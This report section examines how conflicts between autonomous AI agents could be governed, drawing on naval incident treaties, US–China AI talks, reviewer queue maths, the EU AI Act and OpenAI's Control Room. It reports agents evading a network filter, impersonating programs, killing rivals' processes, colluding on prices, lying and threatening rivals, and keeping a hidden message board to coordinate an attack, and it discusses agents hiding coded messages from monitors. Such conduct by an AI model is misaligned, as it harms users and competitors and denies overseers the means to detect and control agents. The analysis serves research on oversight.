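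Models can differ greatly in how readily they recommend escalation. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. Replacing one model with another could therefore change a country's behaviour in a crisis without any change in its policy. However, the models gave only single recommendations and could not react to each other.

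Human players provide a useful comparison, but few studies include them. When researchers gave older models and human experts the same US–China wargame, the two groups' answers overlapped considerably. But the models' simulated discussions contained little real exchange between players and did not reflect the players' different backgrounds. An article in War on the Rocks calls for a research programme to calibrate AI players and "move beyond anecdote".

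### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

States have agreed on rules for dangerous encounters before. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, cut across each other's paths and pretended to attack. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

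The agreement regulated how the two navies' ships and aircraft behaved near each other, but did not limit the size of either navy. Ships had to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions. These include a tie-break rule: when two powered vessels cross, the one with the other on its right gives way. The agreement also banned mock attacks, such as pointing guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. Captains had to use agreed signals to announce certain manoeuvres, and each side had to warn sailors, normally three to five days ahead, of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft.

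Naval officers from both countries met every year to review the incidents. They could discuss a complaint without turning it into a public quarrel between governments. Serious incidents became less common, although better relations in the early 1970s probably helped too.

The Soviet side wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, but the two sides never agreed on any. The agreement instead required ships watching each other to stay far enough away to avoid the risk of collision. A captain can apply that rule, but software needs it expressed as a number or a formula.

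Rules about how to pass also can't settle who has a right to be somewhere. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea. The Americans were asserting a right to pass through waters that the Soviet Union said were closed to them. The collision-avoidance rules were clear enough, but the captains had orders from governments that disagreed about the law. The following year, the two governments agreed on a common interpretation of that law.

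### A similar agreement for autonomous systems

Political scientist Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). The agreement would set expectations for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near another country's forces. The report also suggested marking autonomous systems so that others could recognise them, and keeping them out of certain areas.

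Software could follow some of these rules more consistently than a nervous or ambitious captain. Others would still need people:

| Rule | What software can do | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Send and recognise agreed codes | Whether a signal is a trick |
| Distances | Measure the gap and keep it | What to do if the other side keeps coming |
| Marked zones | Stay out, or switch off weapons at the boundary | Where to draw boundaries in disputed waters |
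| Right of way | Turn or slow down when the rule requires it | Whether to yield to a ship that is deliberately blocking the way |
| No mock attacks | Keep weapons and targeting radar off nearby ships | Whether an opponent's move is an exercise or an attack |

Warning distances can also give people time to act. If two boats are closing at 20 metres per second, a warning at 1 km leaves 50 seconds before they meet. A warning at 10 km leaves more than eight minutes, which is enough for an officer to look at the situation and take control. For two aircraft closing at 500 metres per second, the same 10 km leaves only 20 seconds. An agreement for aircraft would need either much larger distances or a rule that both machines could apply at once, like the one airliners use.

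An opponent can exploit a fixed distance by staying just outside it. Marking a boat as uncrewed could make other crews more willing to ram or capture it. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016 and returned it within days. Identification would still help, since an officer needs to know whether a strange manoeuvre comes from a person or a program before deciding what it means.

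Compliance would be difficult to check because each side can watch how the other's ships behave but can't inspect their software, and an update could change that behaviour overnight. Both sides could review recordings of encounters at annual meetings, like those of the two navies, without revealing their code. These reviews would catch repeated violations, but only after they had happened.

The idea has received little study. The charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether such an agreement was feasible. One participant at the resulting workshop said that people had probably spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the years before, according to Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) later considered similar measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific and warned that most armed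 forces had little experience operating them.

### The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China took a more modest step in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) said the Chinese statement gave few details.

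The American and Chinese accounts already differed in emphasis. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) notes that the Chinese text affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", while the American one announced the dialogue and the channel. She points out that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification, and classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and may reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

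According to China's defence ministry, military officials met separately on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication (*Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, Global Times, 2026). Progress on the memorandum was slow because of disagreements within the American administration, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Tserkovny (2026) in the Russian magazine *Profile*.

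Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address its security risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government included this in its written statements after the talks.

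Bessent's wording leaves the scope unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions", but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The boats and drones in the strait might never make a decision that counts as major until the missiles were in the air. "Involved" is also vague, because an officer who switched on an automatic defence in the morning would have been involved in everything it shot at that afternoon. China's broader phrase, human control, is similarly vague unless the two sides specify who must be able to stop a system and when.

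In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a narrower, clearer agreement. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the White House put this in writing. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

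Less prominent talks dealt with something closer to a working protocol. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers from both countries met from 18 to 20 November to review how their forces had followed existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air. These annual meetings could be a practical place to add signals and distances for uncrewed craft to those rules, because the officers already discuss close encounters and would not need to agree on a definition of AI first.

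### The time a call takes

Governments communicate more slowly than automated weapons act. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two countries set up a direct line the following year, but a direct line doesn't help if one side refuses to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

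Suppose the new AI incident channel works very well, and the right officials are talking ten minutes after the first shot in the strait. A missile fired from 50 km away would have hit its target about seven minutes before the conversation began. Two systems that responded every two seconds could have traded 300 actions. The officials might also have little to tell each other, because they would first have to find out what their own systems had done.

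They could still prevent a second exchange. A government could admit that its boat had drifted off course, order its forces to move apart and offer a recording of the encounter as evidence. Scharre asked in the podcast, "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?" A channel between leaders can help once the shooting pauses, but the boats' own systems have to bring about that pause. The two sides could agree in advance that, after any exchange of fire, their autonomous craft would withdraw and, until a commander gave new orders, shoot only at incoming weapons. Each navy would have to trust that the other had installed the same rule.

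## Obstacles the cases share: human response time, trust and collusion

The two navies would need time for their officers to step in and enough trust to rely on each other's software. The owners of almost any two agents that share a server or a market need the same things. Even when the owners have both time and trust, agents that can settle their disputes can also collude against everyone else.

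### How long people take to respond

Companies rarely publish how long their staff take to stop a misbehaving agent. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the times for one case. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in a network filter and sent questions to a chatbot on the public internet. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and an employee acknowledged it within another three minutes. OpenAI had expected the run to shut down by itself, but it continued until staff stopped it manually, roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

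Noticing the alert took only about 2% of that time. OpenAI had already announced a rule for slow responses. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, a flagged process halts if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule covered this run and had worked, the run would have ended two hours sooner.

Staff in this case only had to stop one agent, which their own employer controlled. When two owners have to agree, a decision can take much longer. OneWeb and SpaceX were willing to talk, yet about 41 hours passed between OneWeb's first email and its satellite's manoeuvre, partly because they waited for better data. Pilots have only five seconds to react to a TCAS instruction, but they just have to follow it.

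### One reviewer and a growing queue

Response times also depend on how many conflicts are waiting. Suppose a reviewer can settle 20 conflicts an hour, or one every three minutes on average. The average time from a conflict's arrival to its decision, in hours, is

average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

where both rates are per hour. With 10 arrivals an hour, this gives 1 ÷ (20 − 10), or a tenth of an hour.

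| Conflicts arriving per hour | Average time to a decision | Average number open |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 15 | 12 minutes | 3 |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 9 |
| 19 | 60 minutes | 19 |

At 19 conflicts an hour, the reviewer still spends about three minutes on each, and the other 57 minutes are waiting time. The reviewer is busy nearly all the time, so there is almost no time to catch up after a busy spell. At 20 or more arrivals an hour, the queue keeps growing.

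The formula assumes a single reviewer who never takes a break. It also assumes that conflicts arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. Nobody withdraws a conflict, and the queue has run long enough to settle down. Conflicts between agents would probably not be independent, because copies of one model often do the same thing at the same moment. The conflicts would then arrive in bursts, which lengthen the wait.

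*SARC* uses a version of this model for several reviewers. It compares the average wait with the time before an action becomes harder to undo. If no reviewer is free within that time, the system refuses the action. But many decisions can come too late even when the average wait is short enough. If each action can be undone for 15 minutes, about 8% of decisions would come too late with 10 arrivals an hour, and about 78% with 19. Refusing those actions is safer than letting them through without review, but like MPAC's freeze, it favours whoever wants nothing to change.

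At 19 arrivals an hour, a second reviewer would cut the average time from 60 minutes to less than four. Each reviewer would then be idle more than half the time, which an employer might see as waste.

Reviewers also get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards, programs that decide which of an agent's actions need human approval. One sends its reviewer five actions a day and the other sends 500. The first reviewer reads every request carefully. The second has less than a minute for each in an eight-hour day, and by the 300th harmless request is clicking "approve" out of habit and may let a malicious action through. The paper finds that safety is greatest when the guard sends only some of the actions it could.

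Giving the reviewer an AI assistant may not solve this. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of teams that check an AI's drafts, shows that the assistant can reduce the average human time per task and still make tasks wait longer. It also finds that careful checking causes more delay when the queue is long, since every extra minute on one draft delays all the others. A busy reviewer therefore has a reason to check less. Suppose settling a conflict by hand takes three minutes and checking an AI's proposed settlement takes one. If the reviewer misses an error in one proposal in ten, and each missed error later takes 25 minutes to repair, the average time per conflict rises to 3.5 minutes and the queue gets longer.

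*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, recommends measuring the load on each reviewer. If the load gets too high, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The framework also suggests slipping known mistakes into the review queue to measure how many the reviewers catch under normal pressure. Both ideas are sensible, but a company can usually pause only its own agents. If two companies share an arbiter, one could flood the queue and delay the other's cases unless each has a quota.

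### Rules beforehand, approval during, review afterwards

People can take part in a conflict at three points:

| When people act | Example from the cases | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beforehand | Engineers calculate which way an airliner should go | Conflicts are fast or very common, and the options are few | The rule may not fit an unexpected case |
| During | A user approves a purchase | Decisions are rare and can wait | Queues and tired reviewers |
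| Afterwards | Naval officers discuss the year's incidents | Someone can repair the harm, or similar cases will recur | The decision comes too late for the people already harmed |

Approval during a conflict gets the most attention, but it is the hardest of the three to scale. Writing a rule takes about the same effort whether it settles ten conflicts or ten million, whereas each approval takes a person's time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would therefore let software handle actions that are low-risk and reversible. People would still approve actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large effect, that reach outside the system, or for which the software's confidence is low.

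For agents with different owners, "outside the system" could include almost every action that matters. Alice's agent acts outside her company whenever it edits code that Bob's company also uses. The owners would have to agree on narrower categories. For example, they could let small edits through if either side can reverse them within a day.

Reviewing a conflict afterward is most useful when it changes the rule. After the Überlingen collision, investigators recommended giving TCAS priority over controllers. This established which instruction pilots should follow on later flights, without requiring anyone to decide faster. Reviewers need records from both sides, but an owner who expects blame may not want to share them.

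### What the EU's oversight rule requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission, *Article 14*, current text). The people responsible must be able to understand a system's limits, monitor it, and ignore or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar means that halts it "in a safe state".

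The rule requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it, but a person doesn't generally have to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

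Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This awareness is useful, but it won't give someone with 500 approval requests a day more time to read them.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. The listed uses include employment, education and migration, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Alice's and Bob's coding agents would probably fall outside both groups.

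Two companies could fully comply with Article 14 and still have no way to settle a conflict between their agents. Each could stop its own system, but the article has no procedure for resolving disagreements between their overseers. A halt that is safe for one agent may also harm the other's user. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a shared service to a new language could leave it broken for everybody.

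### A 35-second stop inside one company

Some companies are building faster ways to stop their AI systems. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that tracks the jobs its models do in the company's research and can shut those jobs down. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), explains how Control Room stops a job. A monitoring program sends Control Room the job's number. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a temporary store of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the system refuses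 all the requests it covers until Control Room is working again.

The 35 seconds begin when a person or program decides to stop the job. In the September incident, most of the delay came between the alert and the stop, so a faster switch helps only if the decision is fast too. Control Room lets the monitoring program pause a job by itself in serious cases, which removes the wait for a person but means false alarms do more harm.

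Blocking a model's output also doesn't necessarily stop a program that its agent has already started on another computer. On Anthropic's migration server, agents wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs. Those scripts could have kept running after the agents themselves had stopped.

Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs, and the company has separate arrangements for shutting down its public services, but neither can stop another company's agents. If an OpenAI agent and a Google agent were overwriting each other's work, OpenAI could stop its own within 35 seconds, but that would leave Google's in control. A stock exchange avoids this problem by halting trading for every participant at once.

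A government might be able to order a wider stop. Stan describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, which would let the secretary of homeland security order a dangerous system to slow down or shut down. Such an order could cover several American companies but would be harder to enforce abroad. Stan also cites experts who warn that large models run in data centres around the world, and that a company may not control all of them.

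### Proving who an agent is and what it may do

Before two agents can settle a conflict, each has to know which agent it is dealing with. On the migration server, an agent running on Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript. Nothing on the server could detect the false name, so the TypeScript agent's guard program would have mistaken the Rust program for one of its own and left it alone.

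Digital signatures can prevent this kind of impersonation. An agent signs its messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Suppose Alice's agent receives a signed message from Bob's agent that claims the login code until Friday. Alice's agent would have to check several things:

1. The signature matches the message and the public key.
2. The key belongs to an agent of Bob's company.
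3. Bob, or someone else with the right to do so, authorised the agent to claim this code.
4. Nobody has withdrawn that authority since.

A signature alone settles only the first point. The second needs a trusted list of keys, and the others need a record of permissions that Bob's company keeps up to date. If a stolen key stays on the list, a thief can pass every check.

Even a genuine account doesn't always identify the agent that uses it. Anderson describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used accounts that other agents had created on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An investigator who relied on the account name would have identified the wrong agent.

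A company could also send 100 copies of an agent into a dispute, because an agent, as Anthropic points out, "can be forked or repurposed at will". If each agent had a vote, the company could outvote everyone else, and if each had its own reputation, the company could discard the copies that had behaved badly. Votes, quotas and reputations should therefore belong to the principal. But if a company can cheaply set up new subsidiaries, it could still gain extra votes and quotas, and replace bad reputations with new ones.

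A known agent may still lie. Anthropic tested how well its models handle this by having an agent make decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the lying scout eventually contradicted an honest report. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, but the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

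Making agents more suspicious of each other could also lead to worse decisions. In another test, Anthropic divided the facts of a decision among four agents. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong choice, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and these separate facts together pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A panel of AI arbiters could make the same mistake by siding with the majority against the one witness who was right, and more suspicious arbiters might do this more often.

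### A coordinator and a standard that rivals accept

Rivals also have to agree on who runs the coordinator. It needs access to their plans to find overlaps, and a competitor could learn a lot from a list of the files a company is about to change. Satellite operators refuse to share planned manoeuvres for similar reasons. Rivals could describe their plans only in broad terms, but the coordinator would then report many overlaps that aren't real conflicts and miss some that are.

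Signed receipts would expose some kinds of cheating. If the coordinator numbers and signs every message it accepts, Alice and Bob can compare their copies of the log and find a missing or altered entry. But they can't prove that the coordinator held back a message for ten seconds before numbering it, and under a "first come, first served" rule, that delay could decide the dispute.

Three independent organisations could run the coordinator together and accept an order of messages only if two of them agree, so that no single one could favour a client. This costs more and takes longer, and it works only if the three are independent. For two companies that already keep their code with the same host, trusting the host is simpler.

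Getting many companies to adopt one protocol may be harder still. Suppose a share *p* of agents support it and agents meet at random. Both sides will support it in a share *p*² of encounters:

| Agents that support the protocol | Encounters in which both do |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 81% |

If agents met at random, the first companies to pay for the protocol would get almost nothing in return. In practice, a group of companies that often work together could benefit much sooner. The owner of a shared service can also require participants to use the protocol, just as exchanges require their members to follow their rules.

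Some companies might prefer to have no protocol. A company whose agents usually win when no rule applies, because they are faster or more aggressive, would lose that advantage under a fair tie-break rule. It might still agree to one if unsettled conflicts did it enough damage, or if a regulator required it.

Regulators may not be able to produce a standard quickly. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. European Parliament Research reports that the bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how AI providers manage quality, and were still working on the rest. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules.

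### Price-fixing with and without a private channel

Agents rarely settle conflicts well without communicating. In the shared computing test by Paliskara and colleagues, agents running on Opus 5 did far worse when they couldn't exchange messages. But agents can also use a channel meant for dividing a computing budget to collude, for example by dividing a market among themselves.

In Anthropic's pricing experiment, agents with a private channel quickly colluded, agreeing on minimum prices by the third round. All the agents paid the same wholesale price and played a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price.

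Suppose the product costs three sellers 10 per unit and they all charge 15, sharing 90 customers equally. Each earns 30 × 5 = 150. A seller that cuts its price to 14 could win every customer and earn 90 × 4 = 360. The others then have to cut their prices too, and if this continues, the price falls close to 10 and everyone's profits almost disappear. Customers benefit from this price war, but the sellers have a reason to prevent it.

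The agents began to collude in the first round, when one told the others that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. None of them had instructions to form a cartel.

Anthropic also counts the agents as colluding when they had no direct channel and matched prices through a public list, but the evidence for this is weaker. Sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price if they competed fiercely. Anthropic doesn't report how far the matching prices were above the wholesale price, which would help to distinguish collusion from competition. The agents may also have chosen the same price because copies of one model tend to make similar decisions.

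That similarity doesn't always lead to cooperation. In another of Anthropic's games, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk to each other, but they all betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered their total reward.

Training can also lead agents to collude. Anderson describes Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels there after Anthropic trained it to resist exploitation by other agents. Anthropic blamed this training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training for Opus 4.8. Training agents to stand up for their users therefore risks making them treat everyone else worse.

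### Whether open, logged channels prevent collusion

One common reply is that agents should settle conflicts only through open, logged channels. Agents could still negotiate, but an investigator could read what they agreed. If an owner allowed no other channel, any private message would be a warning sign. The explicit deal in Anthropic's experiment would have been easy to find in such a log.

Less encouragingly, the agents in that experiment could match prices without exchanging messages, because the price list was completely open. An investigator reading a log would see the prices but couldn't tell whether the agents had colluded. Anthropic didn't test a message channel that the agents knew someone was reading, so these results don't show how much that would deter them from colluding.

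Agents may also create communication channels that nobody intended. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately set up a hidden message board during cybersecurity tests. They used it to share methods and coordinate their attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI once cleared the board without recognizing it, and the agents later set it up again. According to Anderson, there is no public evidence that any of the agents tried to report or stop the attack.

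OpenAI had turned off some of its monitoring for these tests and was using models that refused fewer hacking requests, so the incident is a poor guide to how often agents would do this in ordinary use. It does show that a log of the official channel can miss important messages between agents. To catch them, an owner would have to monitor everything the agents can change, since almost any shared file can carry a message.

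Public communication between AI systems is also of little use if nobody monitors it. In the AI Security Institute's tests, copies of Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories.

A busy market would produce far more messages than people could read, so AI monitors would have to check most of them. Anderson warns that if developers train agents to avoid a monitor's disapproval while collusion is still rewarded, the agents may learn to hide it, perhaps by putting coded messages into harmless-looking text. He recommends building monitors on a different model from the agents, ideally from a different family, so that they are less likely to fail in the same way. He also cites a finding by Makins and colleagues that checking each agent separately fails when a group divides a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. The monitor therefore needs access to the whole group's messages, and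 if the agents belong to several companies, each company has to grant that access.

Limiting what agents can say to each other would leave less room for collusion. Two coding agents need to name a file, an action and a time, but not to discuss prices. A fixed form with only those three fields would stop them from openly proposing a cartel. It would also rule out many useful compromises, and agents could still use a field as a code. For example, if they can choose any second within an hour as the start time, one message can encode any of 3,600 prices.

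Who can read the log also matters. Anthropic's agents matched prices because every seller could see every other seller's price at once. A conflict log open to the whole market could help rivals coordinate in the same way, by showing them each other's plans. The two sides in a dispute need to see the messages about it immediately, and an independent auditor needs to see all of them. Competitors could get a summary later, when it is too late to use as a signal.
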